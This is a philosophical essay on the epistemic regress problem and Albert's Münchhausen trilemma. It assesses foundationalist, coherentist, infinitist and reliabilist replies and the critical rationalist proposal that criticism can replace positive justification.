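# The regress problem and whether criticism can replace positive justification

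## The regress argument and what justification was supposed to do

The regress problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and rational belief, arises from the demand that anyone who holds a claim should have a reason for it. A reason is normally a further claim, and someone can ask for the reason behind that claim too. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over whether such questioning can end satisfactorily, and what becomes of rational belief if it cannot. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, and two philosophers who built on his work, the German Hans Albert and the American William Bartley, conceded that nobody can give any claim final support. They held, unusually, that rational people need no such support as long as they keep their claims open to criticism.

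An everyday case, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, shows how the problem arises. Anna believes that the council will empty her bins tomorrow. When a neighbour asks why, she answers that tomorrow is Tuesday and the lorry comes on Tuesdays. He asks how she knows that tomorrow is Tuesday, and she replies that her phone shows that today is Monday. She trusts the phone because it has agreed with newspapers and other calendars whenever she has compared them, and she trusts her recollection of those comparisons because, she says, her memory is good on such matters. If the neighbour wants a reason for that too, Anna can do one of three things. She can give another reason, then a reason for that one, and so on for as long as he keeps asking. She can say that she remembers her memory being right, which relies on the faculty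 he is asking about. Or she can say that everybody has to trust memory, and offer no further reason.

Nobody would blame Anna for losing patience. But if every way of completing her defence fails, was her belief about the bins ever better than a guess?

The neighbour wants justification from her, but philosophers disagree about what justification is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives three accounts of the good standing that a justified belief has: it is more likely to be true, it is more likely to be knowledge, or the person formed it or holds it responsibly. The differences matter because a critical rationalist might agree that people should hold their beliefs responsibly. But Popper, Albert and Bartley reject positive justification, meaning a reason that shows a claim to be true, or probable, or at least worthy of belief. Justificationism is the view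 that a person holds a claim rationally only if she has positive justification for it, and non-justificationists deny this.

### From the ancient sceptics to Albert

Aristotle describes the regress problem as a dispute between two parties in a passage of the *Posterior Analytics* quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*. One party holds that all knowledge needs demonstration, that demonstration leads to an infinite regress or to premises nobody has demonstrated, and that scientific knowledge is therefore impossible. The other party sees no difficulty, since demonstrations can go in a circle. Aristotle rejected both positions and held that we know some premises without demonstration.

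The fullest ancient version comes from Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE. Sextus was a Pyrrhonian, a member of a sceptical school that aimed at suspending judgement. He lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, and credits them to "the later Sceptics". Historians usually attribute them to one of these, Agrippa. Two of the modes, discrepancy and relativity, give reasons for doubt, because people disagree endlessly and things appear differently to different perceivers. The other three, regress, circular reasoning and hypothesis, block every attempt to settle the disagreement.

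Sextus shows how they work together in a dispute about something people perceive. Another perception cannot settle the dispute, because perceptions are what people are disputing, so it would need a further perception to confirm it, and so on without end. People dispute reasoning as well, so anyone who uses it to settle the matter must defend it by appealing either to more reasoning, which starts another regress, or to perception, which makes the argument circular.

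The opponent may now try to assume something and argue from there. Sextus has three replies. First, if the opponent deserves belief when he assumes something without proof, so does anyone who assumes the opposite. Second, if his assumption is true, he makes it suspect by assuming it when he should have proved it, and if it is false, his argument rests on a falsehood. Third, if assuming things is an acceptable way to establish them, he might as well assume the disputed conclusion without arguing for it. The third reply seems to me the strongest, because it leaves the person who stops at an assumption unable to explain why he stopped there and not one step earlier.

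Sextus concluded that we must suspend judgement, which is a stronger result than a lack of certainty. Modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible, but the Pyrrhonians questioned whether belief is rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Sextus Empiricus*.

Popper met the problem in the work of Jakob Friedrich Fries, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant. *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita* (Havlík 2025) summarizes Popper's account of it. If scientists are not to accept statements dogmatically, they must justify them. If they can justify statements only by other statements, the demand to justify all of them leads to an infinite regress. Avoiding both dogmatism and the regress seems to require psychologism, the doctrine that sense experience, which is not a statement, can justify statements. Fries thought psychologism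 was the way out. Popper counted it as the third member of a trilemma, alongside dogmatism and the regress, and defused all three together as part of his account of where testing stops.

Albert published his own version in 1968, in the *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* (*Treatise on Critical Reason*). He argued that anyone who demands a justification for everything has three options. The first is an infinite regress, which is impossible to carry out in practice and so yields no secure foundation. The second is a logical circle, which relies on statements that had already appeared in need of justification and so yields no secure foundation either. The third is to break off at some point, which is always possible, but doing so arbitrarily suspends the principle of sufficient justification and makes the last statement a dogma. Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron in the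 tall stories who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own pigtail.

Albert's three options are closer to Agrippa's than to Fries's. As Havlík points out, Albert added the circle, which is missing from Popper's report of Fries. He also stopped treating psychologism as a separate option. Fries had appealed to reason's confidence in its own immediate knowledge, which Albert considered another dogma, stated in psychological terms. So none of Albert's three options is a solution, whereas Fries counted one of his as the solution. Anyone who accepts Albert's trilemma can escape it only by giving up the demand that generated it. Havlík finds it strange that Albert dedicated the book to Popper but never discusses Popper's treatment of Fries in it.

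Havlík also doubts that there are three distinct options. A claim usually needs several premises, so the reasons behind it spread out like the branches of a tree, and nothing guarantees that no branch will bend back and meet another. Regress and circle are then two forms of questioning that never stops. This leaves a dilemma between going on and breaking off, which is how Bartley and the later critical rationalist David Miller both put it. The number of options matters little to critical rationalists, who reject both sides of the dilemma, but it matters more to people who hope to defend endless chains or circles as respectable ways of supporting a claim.

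### The argument in steps

The versions share a structure that is easier to assess in numbered steps.

1. A claim has justification only if another claim, its reason, supports it.
2. A reason supports a claim only if the reason already has justification itself.
3. Behind any claim that has justification there must therefore be a chain of reasons that either goes on for ever without repeating or comes back to a claim already in it.
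4. A chain that goes on for ever gives no claim justification.
5. A chain that comes back to a claim already in it gives no claim justification.
6. So no claim has justification.
7. A person holds a claim rationally only if the claim has justification.
8. So nobody holds any claim rationally.

The argument has no separate step for a chain that breaks off because steps 1 and 2 already exclude it. A claim at which the chain stops has no reason behind it, and so has no justification to pass on. Critical rationalists can accept steps 1 to 6 and still avoid the conclusion by denying step 7, which is justificationism. Philosophers who keep justification have to find the fault in an earlier step.

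Step 2 is hard to give up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on foundationalism, a man believes that Fred will die soon because Fred has an untreatable cancer. Once we learn that the cancer is only a hunch, his belief about Fred's death no longer seems justified. Some philosophers also require the man to have justification for thinking that his evidence makes the conclusion probable. Someone who predicts Fred's death from a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm fails this condition if he has no grounds for thinking that palm lines correlate with lifespan, even if they do. The added condition multiplies the regress, because every link between a reason and a claim now needs a reason of its own, as does every link in that further chain. Anna would then need infinitely many infinite chains of reasons to support her belief about the bins. Critics object that the condition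 confuses having justification with being able to show that one has it, but the regress argument needs only the original form of step 2.

### Four answers that keep justification

Foundationalists deny step 1. They hold that some beliefs, which they call basic or foundational, have justification that does not come from any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. They usually argue for this by reversing the regress argument. They say it is absurd to suppose that nobody has justification for anything, and that neither endless chains nor circles provide it, so some beliefs must have it independently of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concedes that this argument assumes justification is possible, which a determined sceptic will not grant. The philosopher Jim Pryor therefore thinks that examples make a better case than the regress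 does. When someone believes that she has a headache, or that black is not white, her justification does not seem to depend on any other proposition.

Foundationalists run into trouble when they say what is special about basic beliefs. Suppose that basic beliefs are those with some feature X. Laurence BonJour, who later became a foundationalist himself, argued that X does not justify a belief unless the believer has grounds for thinking that her belief has X and that beliefs with X tend to be true. Those grounds are further beliefs, so the supposedly basic belief depends on others. Foundationalists have often answered that people are directly aware of some things, such as their own pain, and need no further grounds. BonJour replied, following Wilfrid Sellars, that if the awareness already classifies the experience as pain, it amounts to a judgement, and a judgement needs support. If it classifies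 nothing, it is hard to see how it can support the belief that one is in pain.

Richard Fumerton answers Sellars's dilemma by suggesting that a person has this kind of justification when the fact, her thought of it and the fit between them are all directly present to her. She could then want nothing more. He may be right, but few beliefs pass this test. They mostly concern one's own mind at the present moment, and much more is needed to justify a belief about the bins. Philosophers who want broader foundations lower the standard. On one modest view, Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, the way things appear to a person justifies her beliefs about the world around her until she has grounds for doubt. This view allows Anna's belief about the bins to be justified, though its basis could be wrong.

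Most coherentists reject step 2. They deny that a reason must have justification before it can support anything, because they think beliefs acquire justification together, by forming a coherent whole. A few defend circular inference and so deny step 5, but this is hard to defend, because a claim that already has justification does not need the circle, and one that lacks it has none to contribute. The holistic version is much more attractive. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with a trial in which several witnesses agree, a picture that goes back to C. I. Lewis. No single testimony would be enough for a verdict, but the agreement of all of them may be. Anna's phone, the newspaper and the sound of the neighbours dragging their bins out support one another in a similar way.

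The standard reply to coherentists is the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs can be highly coherent without any contact with the world, like the plot of a careful novel. The courtroom comparison obscures this, I think, because we assume that the witnesses were at the scene. If they had all made up their stories independently, their agreement would still be surprising and need explaining, but truth is the best explanation only because we suppose that each of them had some access to the events. BonJour's own argument creates a further difficulty for coherentists, although he used it in developing a coherence theory. If a feature helps a believer only when she has grounds for thinking that she has it and that it indicates truth, then coherence also helps her only when she has such grounds.

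Peter Klein has defended the remaining option, infinitism, since 1998. Infinitists deny step 4 and hold that full justification requires an endless, non-repeating chain of reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on infinitism, Klein argues that a foundationalist who reaches his last reason can still be asked why reasons of that special kind are likely to be true. If he says that they are not, his stopping point was arbitrary. If he has no view, he should not rely on that last reason. If he says that they are, he has given a further reason, and the chain has not stopped. Infinitists require only that the reasons be available to a person, not that anyone recite them all. People do seem to have infinitely many beliefs available in some sense, for instance that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on.

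Whether Anna has such a series available for her belief about the bins is another matter, and infinitists have produced very few examples of any kind. A worse difficulty, which the philosopher John Post pressed, is that endless chains come too cheaply. To support any claim P, take some other claim Q and build upwards:

- Q & (Q → P)
- R & (R → (Q & (Q → P)))
- S & (S → (R & (R → (Q & (Q → P)))))

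Each line entails the one before it, and the series never ends. Replacing P with not-P throughout gives an equally long chain for the opposite conclusion. If endless chains confer justification, both P and its denial are justified. Klein replies that a proper account of when reasons are available will rule out one of the chains. But then the conditions of availability, rather than the length of the chain, separate truth from falsehood. Carl Ginet, a foundationalist, made the related objection that inference can pass justification from premises to conclusion but cannot create it, so an infinite chain has no source of justification.

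*The Structure of Justification*, a survey of these positions, traces the problems of both infinitism and coherentism to the need for a connection between justification and truth. Reliabilists start from that connection. In a 1979 paper, Alvin Goldman proposed that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the processes that caused it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts. In the simplest form of the view, which Ernest Sosa sets out in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that produces a high enough ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Reliabilists thus deny step 1 as well, and can count as unusual foundationalists. If Anna's memory is in fact reliable, her memory beliefs are justified even if she can say nothing in their defence, and the regress stops at the reliability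 of her memory.

Sosa lists three problems for this simple form. First, any belief comes from many kinds of process (remembering, remembering dates, remembering dates when tired), each with a different success rate, and the definition doesn't settle which one counts. Second, someone who reasons exactly as we do but is deceived by an evil demon all her life would have no justification, which many people find unfair to her. Third, someone may have a reliable faculty but have every reason to think it unreliable. It may be possible to revise the definition to avoid these problems.

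The neighbour's question, whether Anna's memory is reliable, is harder to answer. Saying that her beliefs are justified if it is reliable doesn't answer him. She could try to check a source by using the source itself. Her phone shows Monday, so she concludes that it is Monday and that the phone is right this time. After thirty such days she concludes that the phone has a perfect record. PhilPapers lists this worry, called easy knowledge or bootstrapping, among the four most discussed problems for reliabilists. On a simple reliabilist view each step of Anna's reasoning may be in order, yet she could have "learned" the same things about a broken phone. Reliabilism may well be correct about what justification is, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a source.

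### How far the trilemma reaches

All four answers face serious problems, but none has failed outright, and Albert's trilemma did not rule them all out in advance. In an early review of the *Traktat über kritische Vernunft*, Wigand Siebel observed that Albert takes the principle of sufficient justification to require a perfect justification for every scientific statement, and that the three unacceptable options follow "if that is so". Albert's wording supports Siebel's reading. He rejects the regress and the circle because they provide no secure foundation, and he describes a dogma as a statement whose truth is supposedly certain and which therefore needs no justification.

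A modest foundationalist stops at a claim because things appear that way to her and she has no evidence against it, and she will give the claim up if she finds some. Anna would stop trusting her recollections if her diary began to contradict them, so her present trust is not dogmatic in Albert's sense. Critical rationalists are not alone in accepting fallibilism, the view that any of our claims may be mistaken. Most contemporary foundationalists accept that even a justified foundational belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises Albert as holding that none of the three options provides "any justification at all" and that we should therefore abandon the search for it. The trilemma does not establish this conclusion, which is much stronger than the claim that no foundation is secure.

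The argument may still threaten modest justification, though, because steps 1 to 5 don't mention certainty. They lose little force if "justification" means "some support, however weak", since a mere hunch that Fred has cancer does not even weakly support a prediction that he will die. Sextus targeted belief in general, and he asked people who stop at an assumption why it should count for more than its opposite. The modest foundationalist answers that the assumption appears true to her and its opposite does not. Her answer depends on whether an appearance that nothing contradicts can favour a claim without the further claim that appearances are usually right. I find it plausible that it can, but the trilemma contains no argument either way. The related idea that people are entitled to some claims by default, until someone challenges them, belongs with the question of where criticism may stop.

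Speller (1988), in *Ein Argumentationsspiel um das Münchhausen-Trilemma*, used a strategic game to examine whether the trilemma as it stands can refute foundationalism as a methodology and thereby bring us nearer to critical rationalism. The trilemma works against foundationalists who want infallible foundations, such as Descartes, but it doesn't settle the case against those who accept fallible ones. It does less to support critical rationalism, because someone fully convinced by steps 1 to 6 can follow Sextus and suspend judgement about everything. To prefer Popper, she must also reject step 7, and she needs some account of what people can do with claims that have no justification.

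Siebel doubted that Albert had such an account. He argued that testing a theory requires a criterion fixed in advance. Albert mentions several in passing, including explanatory power. But if he adopts one, he has to justify it, and then justify that justification, which puts him back in the trilemma. If he declines to justify it, he has merely made a decision and can only keep silent about his grounds. Siebel thought that scientists justify a claim by drawing in the whole context of experience around it, which is close to coherentism.

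The objection, as Siebel states it, begs the question. It assumes that a criterion needs justification before anyone may use it, which extends step 2 from claims to standards, but Albert had given up that demand. He wanted to treat the principle of justification itself as a hypothesis and compare it with a rival, the principle of critical testing, and criteria can be hypotheses in the same sense. Still, the objection leaves critical rationalists to explain how a person can find a real error using a standard that nothing supports, and why anybody should take the result seriously.

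### What people wanted from justification

How much critical rationalists must provide in place of justification depends on what justification was for. People have wanted it to do quite different things, and a substitute might do one well but fail at another.

According to Havlík, traditional epistemologists began with the distinction between knowledge and mere opinion, and one use of justification was to tell the two apart. Anna's belief about Tuesday was supposed to count as knowledge, and the palm reader's prediction as mere opinion. If no claim is justified, both count as mere opinion, and critical rationalists need another way to distinguish them.

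Justification was also meant to bring inquiry to an end. Anna and her neighbour cannot talk all night, and with a foundation they would have known when further questions were out of place. Without one, it is hard to tell whether they stopped at a proper point or because someone was exhausted or refused to listen.

Even if she suspends judgement about whether the lorry will come, she must decide whether to put the bins out this evening. People wanted to use justification to choose which of several claims to believe and act on. In practice they rely heavily on past success, such as the lorry having come every Tuesday so far. Popper denied that observations can make a theory probable, so he has to explain what use such a record is.

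A more philosophical use of justification is to defend reason itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on critical rationalism, Bartley came to the subject through defenders of religion who argued that everyone has to start somewhere and every starting point is arbitrary, so a commitment to reason is no more rational than a commitment to a faith. A justification of reason would have answered them, as would a justification of logic, on which every argument relies, including criticism.

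Finally, people wanted justification to entitle them to trust their sources. Most of what anyone believes comes from memory, instruments and other people, and nobody can check more than a fraction of it. Anna compared her phone with the newspaper a few times, and she would like a reason to rely on the phone on all the other days.

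## Testing a claim without first supporting it

Critical rationalists think that Anna's neighbour has been asking the wrong question. He asks why she believes the lorry will come tomorrow, and whatever she answers, he can ask why again. Miller (2007), in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, suggests answering "Why do you think that?" with "What is wrong with thinking that?" The neighbour might reply that today is a public holiday and the lorry comes a day late after public holidays. If he is right, Anna's belief is false, however reliable her phone and memory are. If he can find nothing wrong with her belief, she can keep it for now without telling him what supports it.

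### The procedure

The method has four steps.

1. State the claim definitely enough for something to count against it.
2. Deduce consequences from the claim, adding other assumptions where necessary.
3. Look for a consequence that is false, especially where the claim seems most likely to fail.
4. If one turns up, reject the claim, or repair it and test the new version. If none turns up, keep the claim for now.

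None of these steps requires anyone to know where the claim came from. Lam (2007) explains in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* that Popper thought people who ask the traditional question "How do you know?" wrongly assume that a claim gets its validity from its source. He made an exception for historical claims, but in general he wanted people to examine what someone asserts rather than how they came to assert it. Even if Anna had dreamt that the lorry comes on Tuesdays, she could test the claim exactly as if she had read it on the council's website.

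Step 1 is needed because scientists have to entertain a general hypothesis before they can investigate it. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller (2007) says that the hypothesis is literally a prejudice at that stage, and that scientists can try either to confirm it or to correct it. Miller thinks that confirmation comforts people but teaches them nothing, so the only objective purpose of an investigation is to find out how wrong the hypothesis is. Observations can show this only if they could conflict with the hypothesis. If Anna had said that the lorry will come when it is ready, no observation could have shown her to be wrong, and her claim would not have helped anyone who needed their bins emptied.

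An example from arithmetic shows all four steps. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n, starting from 0. (A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself.) The claim is definite, since a single value that is not prime would refute it. Its consequences are also easy to deduce, because each n gives a value that should be prime. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. The values remain prime up to n = 39, where the value is 1601, so the claim passes its first forty tests. But at n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

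A good critic could have found this counterexample without working through the first forty cases. The formula equals n(n + 1) + 41, so its value is divisible by 41 whenever n or n + 1 is. The first such n above 0 is 40, where the value is 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41, so testing that one case is enough to refute the claim.

The claim's defender might repair it by saying that the value is prime for every n from 0 to 39. This is true but leaves out larger numbers, which the original claim covered. Or he might say that the value is prime unless n or n + 1 is a multiple of 41. This version covers far more numbers. It holds for n = 42 and n = 43, where the values are 1847 and 1933, but fails at n = 44, where the value is 2021, or 43 × 47. He still learns more from this bolder repair than from the cautious one, because he finds out that the formula has exceptions of more than one kind.

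The philosopher Hans Reichenbach raised a serious difficulty for Popper early on when he objected that people can protect any theory from refutation by adjusting it to fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on critical rationalism, Popper answered with a rule of method that we should replace a refuted theory with the new alternative that is easiest to falsify. This rule favours bolder repairs, but it is not a law of logic. Someone can choose a more cautious repair without contradicting himself, though he then stops trying to find out about the cases it leaves out.

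### Why one failure outweighs forty successes

Suppose that a claim T entails a consequence C. If C is false, T must be false, because if T were true, C would be too. If C is true, nothing follows about whether T is true. For example, the claim that the lorry comes every weekday entails that it comes on Tuesdays. The lorry does come on Tuesdays, but the claim is false, as Anna would discover by waiting for it on a Wednesday. A valid argument transmits truth from its premises to its conclusion, and falsity from its conclusion back to its premises. Lam quotes Popper's view that this transmission of falsity makes formal logic the instrument of rational criticism.

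When a consequence depends on several premises, its falsity shows only that at least one of them is false. If the lorry does not arrive on Tuesday, Anna may have the wrong day, or the lorry may have broken down. In the prime-number example, the only other premises are those of ordinary arithmetic, which nobody is likely to reject. In other cases it can be hard to decide which premise to reject, and that problem is part of the question of where a criticism may stop.

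The asymmetry also depends on the form of the claim. One example proves the statement that n² + n + 41 is not prime for some whole number n, but no number of failed searches could refute it. This statement is the denial of the original claim, so anyone who refutes the original proves its denial, and may therefore have supplied positive justification after all.

For mathematics the answer seems to be yes, at least for anyone who accepts the arithmetic. Joseph Agassi, a student of Popper's and often a critic of his, makes the same distinction in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* (2012), noting that a logical disproof is itself a proof but an empirical disproof is not. A report of a black swan contradicts the theory that all swans are white, but the observer may have misidentified the bird, so the refutation is no more certain than the report. The asymmetry that remains is between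 two inferences. A true report of a black swan entails that the theory is false, whereas no number of true reports of white swans would entail that it is true.

### Begging the question and reductio

An argument begs the question when its premises already assume its conclusion. In a reductio, a critic assumes a claim and derives a contradiction or a falsehood from it. The two are easy to confuse because the disputed claim appears among the premises in both. Miller insists on the difference, because people can learn from a reductio that they were wrong but learn nothing from an argument that begs the question.

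One of his examples is the law that heated metals expand in proportion to the rise in temperature. Suppose a physicist tests it on an iron rod, using a mercury thermometer. Mercury is also a metal, and the thermometer's marks are evenly spaced on the assumption that it obeys the law. If the rod and the mercury expand in proportion to each other, the physicist has not supported the law, because both might depart from it in the same way. If they do not, and her readings are correct, at least one of them breaks the law, so she has refuted it even though she relied on it to measure the temperature.

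Miller finds that even writers who know the difference between the two forms of argument confuse them. A publisher's catalogue praised James Harris's book *Against Relativism* for exposing a fatal flaw in every radical relativist's position: "they must assume what they seek to refute". Miller does not want to defend relativism, but he denies that this is a flaw. If a relativist starts from realist doctrines and validly derives a conclusion that contradicts them, the realist has a problem, and he cannot answer it by complaining that the relativist borrowed the doctrines from him. Critics have similarly objected to the physicist Werner Heisenberg's use of causal arguments to deny that causality holds everywhere. In both cases the critics would do better to look for an invalid step or a false extra premise.

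Critical rationalists therefore say that criticism avoids the circularity that justification cannot. A person who tries to justify a claim cannot use that claim as a premise and needs more secure premises. A critic can use the claim as a premise because she assumes it only to see what goes wrong. She can often take her standards from the person she is criticising, which partly answers Siebel's view that a critic must justify her standard before applying it. For example, someone who says that n² + n + 41 is always prime cannot dismiss the result at n = 40 without dismissing the arithmetic on which his own claim depends. A critic who shares fewer assumptions with her opponent has a harder task.

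Miller goes further and says that any argument meant to justify a claim is almost inevitably circular, which seems to overstate the point. Paitlová (2025), in *Hans Albert a kritická racionalita*, reports that Albert also stressed that a deduction only transforms what its premises already contain, and that he used this against Descartes's hope of deriving substantial knowledge from a few nearly empty principles. But people do not always see what their premises contain. A mathematician can lead a doubter from axioms they both accept to a theorem he would have denied, and it would be odd to accuse her of begging the question. Miller needs only the weaker claim that a valid argument gives its conclusion no better support than the premises had, so anyone who wants final support must then ask about the premises. That restarts the regress, but a critic who wants only to find an error does not need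 to enter it.

### From falsification to criticism in general

Popper did not begin with a general theory of criticism. In the late 1920s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, recognised two kinds of knowledge: what people can justify by formal proof, and what they can justify by observation. In a manuscript of 1932–33 Popper still shared much of this outlook. He had given up hope of proving scientific theories, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he thought that true reports of observations could conclusively prove a theory false. By the time of *Logik der Forschung* (1934), later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he accepted such reports only provisionally. As Miller describes their new role, scientists rely on observation reports because they are easy to check and replace, even though they are not firm.

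Popper's 1934 theory covered only science, but he soon needed one that covered more. His own rules of method were prescriptions for scientists, not hypotheses, so experiments could not refute them. He also wanted to defend open societies against fascism and communism, and to argue about metaphysical questions such as determinism. If only refutable theories could be discussed rationally, none of these subjects could be. Outside science, he therefore replaced refutation with the broader notion of criticism.

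In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper criticised what he called comprehensive rationalism, the principle that people should discard every assumption that neither argument nor experience can support. The principle itself has no such support, so anyone who accepts it should discard it. Popper proposed instead a readiness to listen to criticism, in which each party admits that he may be wrong and the other right. Lam recounts that Popper, late in life, traced this idea to a young Nazi from Carinthia who had told him, not long before 1933, "I don't argue: I shoot!" *Pancritical rationalism*, a discussion of Bartley's theory, points out that the book's first edition already contained the general thesis that people can in principle criticise any assumption. But Popper also described his position as resting on an "irrational faith in reason". Whether he needed such a faith depends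 on whether critical rationalists can apply their method to itself.

Bartley, who had studied with Popper, regarded the faith as a remnant of justificationism, and in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) he traced it to the way philosophers usually criticise. They take an authority such as sense experience or the intellect for granted, and reject a position because they cannot derive it from that authority or because it contradicts that authority. To criticise a position in this way is to try to justify it and fail. An empiricist who does this consistently has to give up a great deal. Lam quotes Bartley's observation that Hume's arguments exclude not only claims about God and angels but also scientific laws, memory and the existence of other people.

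Bartley thought philosophers had tied criticism to justification through one hidden assumption, that every merit a statement can have passes from premises to conclusion, as truth does. If that were so, the natural way to assess a statement would be to check whether it had inherited its merits from a good source. But most properties of statements are not passed on like this. For example, the empirical statement "It is raining" entails "Either it is raining or it is not", which is not empirical. A critic can therefore ask whether a position has false consequences or fails at the task it was proposed for, instead of asking what it inherits.

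The neighbour can criticise Anna's belief in two ways. If he says that she has not established that tomorrow is Tuesday, he has pointed to a missing justification, but her belief may still be true. If he says that today is a public holiday, he has given her a reason to think that the lorry will not come. This distinction is harder to observe consistently than it looks. *Pancritical rationalism* points out a case where Bartley himself recommends abandoning a position because its supporting argument is invalid. His own theory does not require this, because a true claim can be supported by a bad argument.

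Albert came to critical rationalism from the opposite position. After the Second World War he followed the philosopher Hugo Dingler, who defended the final justification of all scientific statements, and he applied Dingler's theory of knowledge in his dissertation on neoclassical economics. In his short intellectual memoir *Moje verze kritického racionalismu*, Albert (2025) says that the Viennese philosopher Viktor Kraft's criticism persuaded him to leave Dingler's pragmatism. He then turned to positivism, and became a critical rationalist after meeting Popper at Alpbach in 1958. In his dissertation he had already criticized how people use the principle of sufficient reason, and he returned to this criticism when he developed his own method.

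In the *Traktat*, Albert replaces the principle of sufficient justification with a principle of critical examination, which requires people to discuss all relevant statements using rational arguments. On Paitlová's account, he accepts that people lose certainty this way, but thinks they had only manufactured it for themselves. In return, they can hope to approach the truth by constructing testable theories and discussing them critically, with every solution to a problem remaining open to revision.

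That hope depends on more than the logic of refutation. There are infinitely many false claims about the values of n² + n + 41, and someone could spend a lifetime refuting them without getting any closer to a true one. Albert argues against the demand for justification on the ground that people who obey it consistently cannot succeed, but he does not promise that critical examination will.

### Bartley's four checks

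Anyone who tells people to criticise should also tell them what to look for. Bartley named four checks, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in terms close to these:

- Does the idea solve an important problem?
- Is it consistent with itself?
- Is it unrefuted?
- Is it consistent with science?

A critic can show that an idea contradicts itself without using any premises from outside it, which makes this the purest case of a reductio. To refute an idea by experience, she needs a report that both sides accept. She can also criticise an idea for failing to solve the problem it was meant to solve, even if the idea is true. For example, "The bin lorry will come one day" is almost certainly true, but it does not help Anna decide whether to put her bins out tonight.

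Most critical rationalists accept these three checks, but they have been more cautious about requiring consistency with science, because scientists make mistakes and their theories sometimes conflict with one another. The encyclopedia's example is Michael Faraday, who thought of electricity and magnetism in terms of fields while his competitors assumed with Newton that all forces act at a distance. His metaphysics contradicted the established physics of his time, but it allowed him to construct better physical theories than his competitors did. If he had treated the conflict as a refutation, he would have abandoned a very fruitful idea.

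Lam, drawing on a later essay by Bartley, instead describes the disputed check as comparing a theory with other theories. If two theories contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but it does not follow that the newer one is. A critic who always sides with established science gives it the kind of authority that Bartley wanted to remove from criticism.

Albert gave science more weight. His postulate of congruence, as Paitlová explains it, requires philosophers to relate their theories of knowledge to scientific results, because the sciences have so far done best at describing reality. Albert also thought an important task of philosophy was to criticise views incompatible with the scientific picture of the world, and he spent much of his career doing this in disputes with theologians. But if Faraday could defy the physics of his day, a theologian could claim the same right. If Albert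 replies that science has a better record, he needs to explain why a good record should count.

Agassi's work on Faraday suggests a more modest version of the check. He argued that people can criticise a metaphysical idea when it competes with a rival to produce theories that observation could refute. On this view, someone whose idea conflicts with science has a problem to solve. Faraday solved his by producing physical theories that others could test. The theologian may try something similar, and if he offers nothing of that kind, Albert can object to that without treating physics as infallible.

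### When criticism is worth anything

Even with these checks, "open to criticism" may be too vague a description of rationality. An objection associated with Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked with Popper, is that calling a position criticisable is uninformative until someone names the forms of criticism. An astrologer can sincerely declare himself open to criticism, but if he never says what sort of failure would count against his claims, he has not committed himself to giving any of them up.

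*Pancritical rationalism* quotes Popper's general answer, that rational criticism always tries to derive unacceptable conclusions from a claim. Lam reports that Popper also listed the contradictions a critic may look for: within the theory, between it and another theory that people have some reason to accept, and between it and statements of fact. The phrase "some reason to accept" is awkward for a non-justificationist, and "unacceptable" leaves the same question open for claims in ethics or metaphysics. Bartley's checks are more definite, but they too must be worked out in detail for each subject. Lakatos himself did this for mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*, using historical cases to show how mathematicians found counterexamples to accepted proofs and improved the proofs in response. The objection is sound against the bare slogan, but it loses its force wherever critics have worked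 out, as Lakatos did, what a mistake in their subject looks like.

Agassi's objection is harder to meet because it applies even when people know how to criticise. He points out that medieval scholastics argued expertly and in detail, but judges that their criticism produced no progress. He also considers the Talmudic tradition highly critical within certain bounds but not highly rational. If every critical discussion made its participants critical rationalists, the name would mean very little. Critical rationalists must therefore distinguish effective criticism from ineffective criticism.

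Agassi faults the scholastics for deliberately keeping their basic framework out of the discussion. The obvious remedy is to require people to expose their ideas, including the framework, to as much criticism as possible. Popper hoped this demand would also discourage ad hoc repairs, but Agassi finds counterexamples here too. Engineers constantly test theories that are very open to criticism and also thoroughly ad hoc, while theories at the frontier of research, which interest scientists more, are often barely testable. He and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend added that suspending criticism for a while is sometimes wise, and Popper agreed, citing Galileo.

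Agassi also offers a bolder defence, that criticism is itself intellectual progress rather than a cause of it. Taken literally, this would mean that the scholastics made progress after all. The claim can therefore hold only for effective criticism, and it cannot explain what makes criticism effective.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Miller among the critical rationalists who have tried to manage without special rules of method, and complains that he relies on logic and an interest in truth and so rules out almost nothing. This is not quite fair, because in his Oxford lecture Miller recommends bold conjectures that are easy to falsify if they are false, the severest criticism of them, and unadventurous auxiliary assumptions in the tests. But he does not demand that anyone follow these rules, and a scholastic who declined would have broken no principle of reason as Miller understands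 it.

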